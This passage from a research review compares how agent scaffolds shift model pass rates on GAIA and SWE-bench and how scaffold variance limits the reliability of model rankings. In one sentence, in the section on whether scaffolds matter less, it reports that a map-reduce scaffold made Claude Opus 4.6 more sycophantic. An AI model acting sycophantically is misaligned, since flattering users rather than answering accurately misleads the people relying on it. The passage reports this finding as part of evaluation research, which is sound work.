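Here δ is the size of the interaction. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point interaction takes 18 runs of each configuration, compared with nine for a two-point gap. Testing for an interaction also requires four configurations instead of two, so the total rises from 18 runs to 72. Few studies of agents do nearly this many runs, so most can detect only large interactions.

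### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace set out to measure how much scaffold effects vary between models, and preregistered four predictions:

1. Scaffolds would differ by at least ten points for at least one model on GAIA's easiest questions, Level 1.
2. The strongest models would have smaller gaps between scaffolds than mid-range ones.
3. The scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater would beat the single-agent ReAct scaffold on the harder Level 2 questions but not on Level 1.
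4. A scaffold that plans first and then executes the plan would do best on questions that involve reading files.

The first prediction held easily. On Level 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 45.9% of trials in both ReAct and the three-role scaffold, but only 22.6% in the planner-then-executor scaffold. The Level 2 pass rates are below, based on 258 trials per configuration. Figures in brackets exclude trials that hit a software fault.

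| Base model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap, and the one Starace emphasises, is 28 points between ReAct and the three-role scaffold with Opus 4.7. Its size depends on how we treat trials that ended early because Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This affected 314 trials in the study, all with Claude models and none with ReAct, which used a different web tool.

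On Level 2, the fault occurred in 43 of Opus 4.7's trials in the three-role scaffold. The gap is 14 points if all 43 count as failures, and would be 31 if they had all passed. Dropping them gives a gap of 28 points, but assumes they would have passed as often as the other trials. That rate may be too high, because the fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web results from the history. The software does this in long trials, which are more common on hard questions.

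The difference in tools is a bigger problem. ReAct gave the model a web browser that it operated page by page, while the other two scaffolds gave it a web search tool and a text editor instead. Starace had planned to use the same tools in all three, and acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct measure the combined effect of tools and design. The three-role scaffold led ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the Claude models (excluding the faulty trials), but by only six with Gemini and two with GPT-5.5. Starace interprets this as showing that some model families benefit more than others from several roles. It could equally mean that the Claude models were worse than Gemini and GPT-5.5 at using ReAct's browser.

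The two planning scaffolds share the same tools, so comparing them avoids this confound. Opus 4.7's 28-point gap then shrinks to one point. Haiku scored 26 points lower in the planner-then-executor scaffold than in the three-role one, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. This is the study's best evidence of an interaction, because neither the choice of tools nor the fault can explain differences this large. (Haiku's deficit is still 20 points if the faulty trials count as failures, and Gemini had none.)

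Starace considers the second prediction refuted, because Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on Level 2. Without the faulty trials, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points on Level 1, as predicted, but 26, 22 and 28 on Level 2. That is enough to reject a general rule that stronger models are less sensitive, but not to establish the reverse, since Gemini and GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps on Level 2 than any of the Claude models. If we compare only the two scaffolds with the same tools, the weakest model is the most sensitive and Opus 4.7 the least.

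The third prediction held for the Claude models, though the doubt about the browser applies here too. The fourth failed, but there was little evidence to test it because only 16 questions came with a document. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all of those at Level 2 correctly with ReAct, so planning couldn't have helped.

Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, contrary to the original plan. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length, so these gaps may not hold in normal use.

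### Gaps of 30 points on a public leaderboard

Leaderboards cover many more combinations of model and scaffold than any one experiment. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits 254 submissions to four SWE-bench task sets. Its main analysis uses the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, only 61 of which list a single model in a usable form.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet across eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o across six. By comparison, the top 30 submissions are all within 8.8 points of one another.

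The order of the scaffolds also changes with the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions, and six remained significant after Holm's correction. In one, the EPAM-AI scaffold was ahead of the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but behind it with GPT-4o, and the lead and the deficit add up to 15.1 points. Most of that is the deficit with GPT-4o. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that GPT-4o passed 26% of tasks in EPAM-AI and 38% to 39% in Agentless and a third scaffold, AutoCodeRover. EPAM-AI's lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet must therefore have been only two or three points.

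Even that small lead depends on which version of EPAM-AI is counted. Its team submitted three results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different dates, with 198, 277 and 314 tasks passed, and Liu and colleagues used the average. With the first version alone, EPAM-AI would have been well behind Agentless, and the ranking would not have reversed. The size of its disadvantage would still have depended on the model, but the interaction would have been weaker.

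Liu and colleagues also applied McNemar's test to each pair of neighbours in the top 30. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours' totals typically differed by one task, although they disagreed on about 61. Among all 435 possible pairs in the top 30, however, 41 differed significantly after correction, mostly because they were further apart. On the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed.

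### Why leaderboard ranges are so wide

Controlled comparisons on coding tasks have mostly found smaller gaps between scaffolds. The largest gap in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table is 7.5 points, and the largest Liu and Han found on their 447-task set was about nine points. Leaderboard ranges can be much wider for several reasons that have little to do with scaffold design.

The submissions also differ in date. EPAM-AI's three submissions list the same model and scaffold names, but their scores span 23 points, which is most of the 29.8-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later versions had months of further development, and their developers could learn from other teams' results in the meantime.

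Teams also put in different amounts of effort and money. One may submit an early prototype, while another tunes its prompts for weeks and lets the agent choose among several attempts. The public records don't reliably include the number of attempts. Teams also tend to pick a model that works well in their scaffold and then adapt the scaffold further to that model.

The last reason is that the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared. If scaffold scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations for three scaffolds and 3.0 for nine. A leaderboard with nine scaffolds would therefore show, on average, a range about 75% wider than an experiment with three, even if both drew their scaffolds from the same population.

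Bulut tried to separate the contributions of model and scaffold with a statistical model of 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular combination for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so for most runs the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlap enough to compare, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These estimates are still imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

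Bulut then predicted the scores of 36 combinations that were left out of the statistical model's data, although the data included each language model and scaffold in other combinations. The predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points, while averaging the same language model's scores in other scaffolds was off by 7.2. On this leaderboard, a scaffold's record with other models did not help predict its score with a new one. This is partly because the models vary widely and go back to 2023, but a scaffold's leaderboard position is still a poor basis for choosing it.

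### Why more tasks can't replace more scaffolds

When a model's score depends on the scaffold, adding tasks makes the score more precise without making it more general. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out what this means for ranking models. Suppose every model attempts *N* tasks in each of *J* scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is:

reliability = *M*/(*M* + *T*/*N* + *S*/*J* + *E*/(*N* × *J*))

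*M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, *S* is the variance from models working better in some scaffolds than others, and *E* is the remaining variance, including variation between runs. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and 0 means they reflect none. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't change the ranking.

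Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*N* and the last term, but *S*/*J* stays the same. With unlimited tasks, reliability can therefore rise no higher than *M*/(*M* + *S*/*J*). Take invented values of 1 for *M*, *T* and *S*, and 3.3 for *E*:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Trials per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.78 |

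Using four times as many tasks barely raises reliability, while running the same number of extra trials in three other scaffolds raises it from 0.48 to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances from the data in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. Most of these benchmarks have one scaffold designed for them and one general-purpose scaffold. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks. An unlimited number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

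Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Here *S* counts as signal instead of noise, because the ranking should reflect how unusually well a model works in a particular scaffold. A leaderboard can therefore be very reliable for ranking the tested agents but poor at showing which model is best.

The individual estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. For Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so the scaffolds there may agree moderately or hardly at all. But the argument about unlimited tasks doesn't depend on these estimates, because it follows from the formula whenever *S* is above zero.

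The same reasoning applies to ranking scaffolds, except that *M* is now the lasting variance between scaffolds and *J* is the number of models. Comparing two scaffolds with one model on 5,000 tasks would measure their difference very precisely for that model, but *S*/*J* would be as large as with 50 tasks. Researchers who want to say which scaffold is better in general should use part of the budget to test a second and third model.

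A similar limit applies to the kind of task. Testing a scaffold on more bugs from the same projects can't show whether it is good at customer service. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across different kinds of agent work from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

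McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models keep absorbing the scaffold into their weights. This is plausible because early scaffolds prompted the model to plan, check its work and recover from errors, and developers can train models to do these things unprompted. If this continues, differences between scaffolds should shrink, and comparing them will matter less each year.

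*TeachRSI²* (2026) tested this directly and found some support. The researchers improved a model and its scaffold, then compared the full scaffold with a minimal one that had the same tools but none of the learned advice. Training raised the model's score in the minimal scaffold from 42.1% to 50.1%, while the benefit of the advice fell by only 1.6 points.

Fan and colleagues' planner fits the same pattern, since it raised the pass rate of the smallest model but not of the strongest ones. Some recent models' scores also vary little between scaffolds. In *RIFT* (2026), which asks agents to reconstruct interactive worlds in physics simulators, GPT-6 Astra scored between 39.7 and 43.8 in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 in Claude Code, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. However, the set had only 30 tasks.

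*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* suggests that a very small scaffold can be enough. Four models worked through 58 chains of coding requests, and none had a higher pass rate in Codex, OpenHands or Pi than in mini-SWE-agent. The pass rate was significantly lower in five of the 12 comparisons, and the largest drop was 29.3 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. If elaborate scaffolds no longer help but can still lower pass rates that much, the choice of scaffold matters a good deal.

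Models of the same generation also respond differently to the same scaffold, which is further evidence against the claim. OpenCode was the worst scaffold for one of Liu and Han's models and the best for another, and map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick less so. If scaffold effects were declining in general, these differences would have to shrink too.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They analysed the same leaderboard data as Hardy and colleagues. After controlling for benchmark and cost, they found that the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The specialised scaffold helped every model on ScienceAgentBench, but on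 GAIA it helped some and hurt others.

Their ranking of scaffolds above models is weaker than it sounds. Strong models usually cost more, so adjusting for cost removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's. Hardy and colleagues, who didn't adjust for cost, couldn't tell clearly whether lasting differences were larger between models or between scaffolds. They did estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents sharing a model agree on most tasks, which suggests the opposite, but their agents all worked on one benchmark.

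Gundlach and colleagues also say that their data can't show how scaffold effects change over time. They base their expectation for the future partly on the idea that companies will develop models and scaffolds together, so that each works best with the other. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, which would fit this idea, but the result could also mean that Claude Code is a good scaffold in general.

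Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gaps in percentage points. The closer a model gets to solving every task, the fewer points a scaffold can add. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling failed 1.9 times as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode (15.9% against 8.4%), and the stronger Kimi K3 failed 1.7 times as many (4.0% against 2.3%). Measured by failures, the choice of scaffold mattered almost as much for the stronger model, even though the gap was 7.5 points with Inkling and 1.7 with Kimi K3. However, Kimi K3's ratio rests on only 26 failures in Pi and 15 in OpenCode.

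People also give stronger models harder work. The review *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that extra structure mainly makes up for models' weaknesses on short problems but can help strong models complete complex ones. Starace's gaps for the Claude models shrank with the stronger models on Level 1 but not on Level 2, which would fit this conclusion if the tools hadn't differed. To settle the question, researchers would need to run several generations of models in the same scaffolds and keep replacing the tasks with harder ones, so that each generation still failed about half of them.
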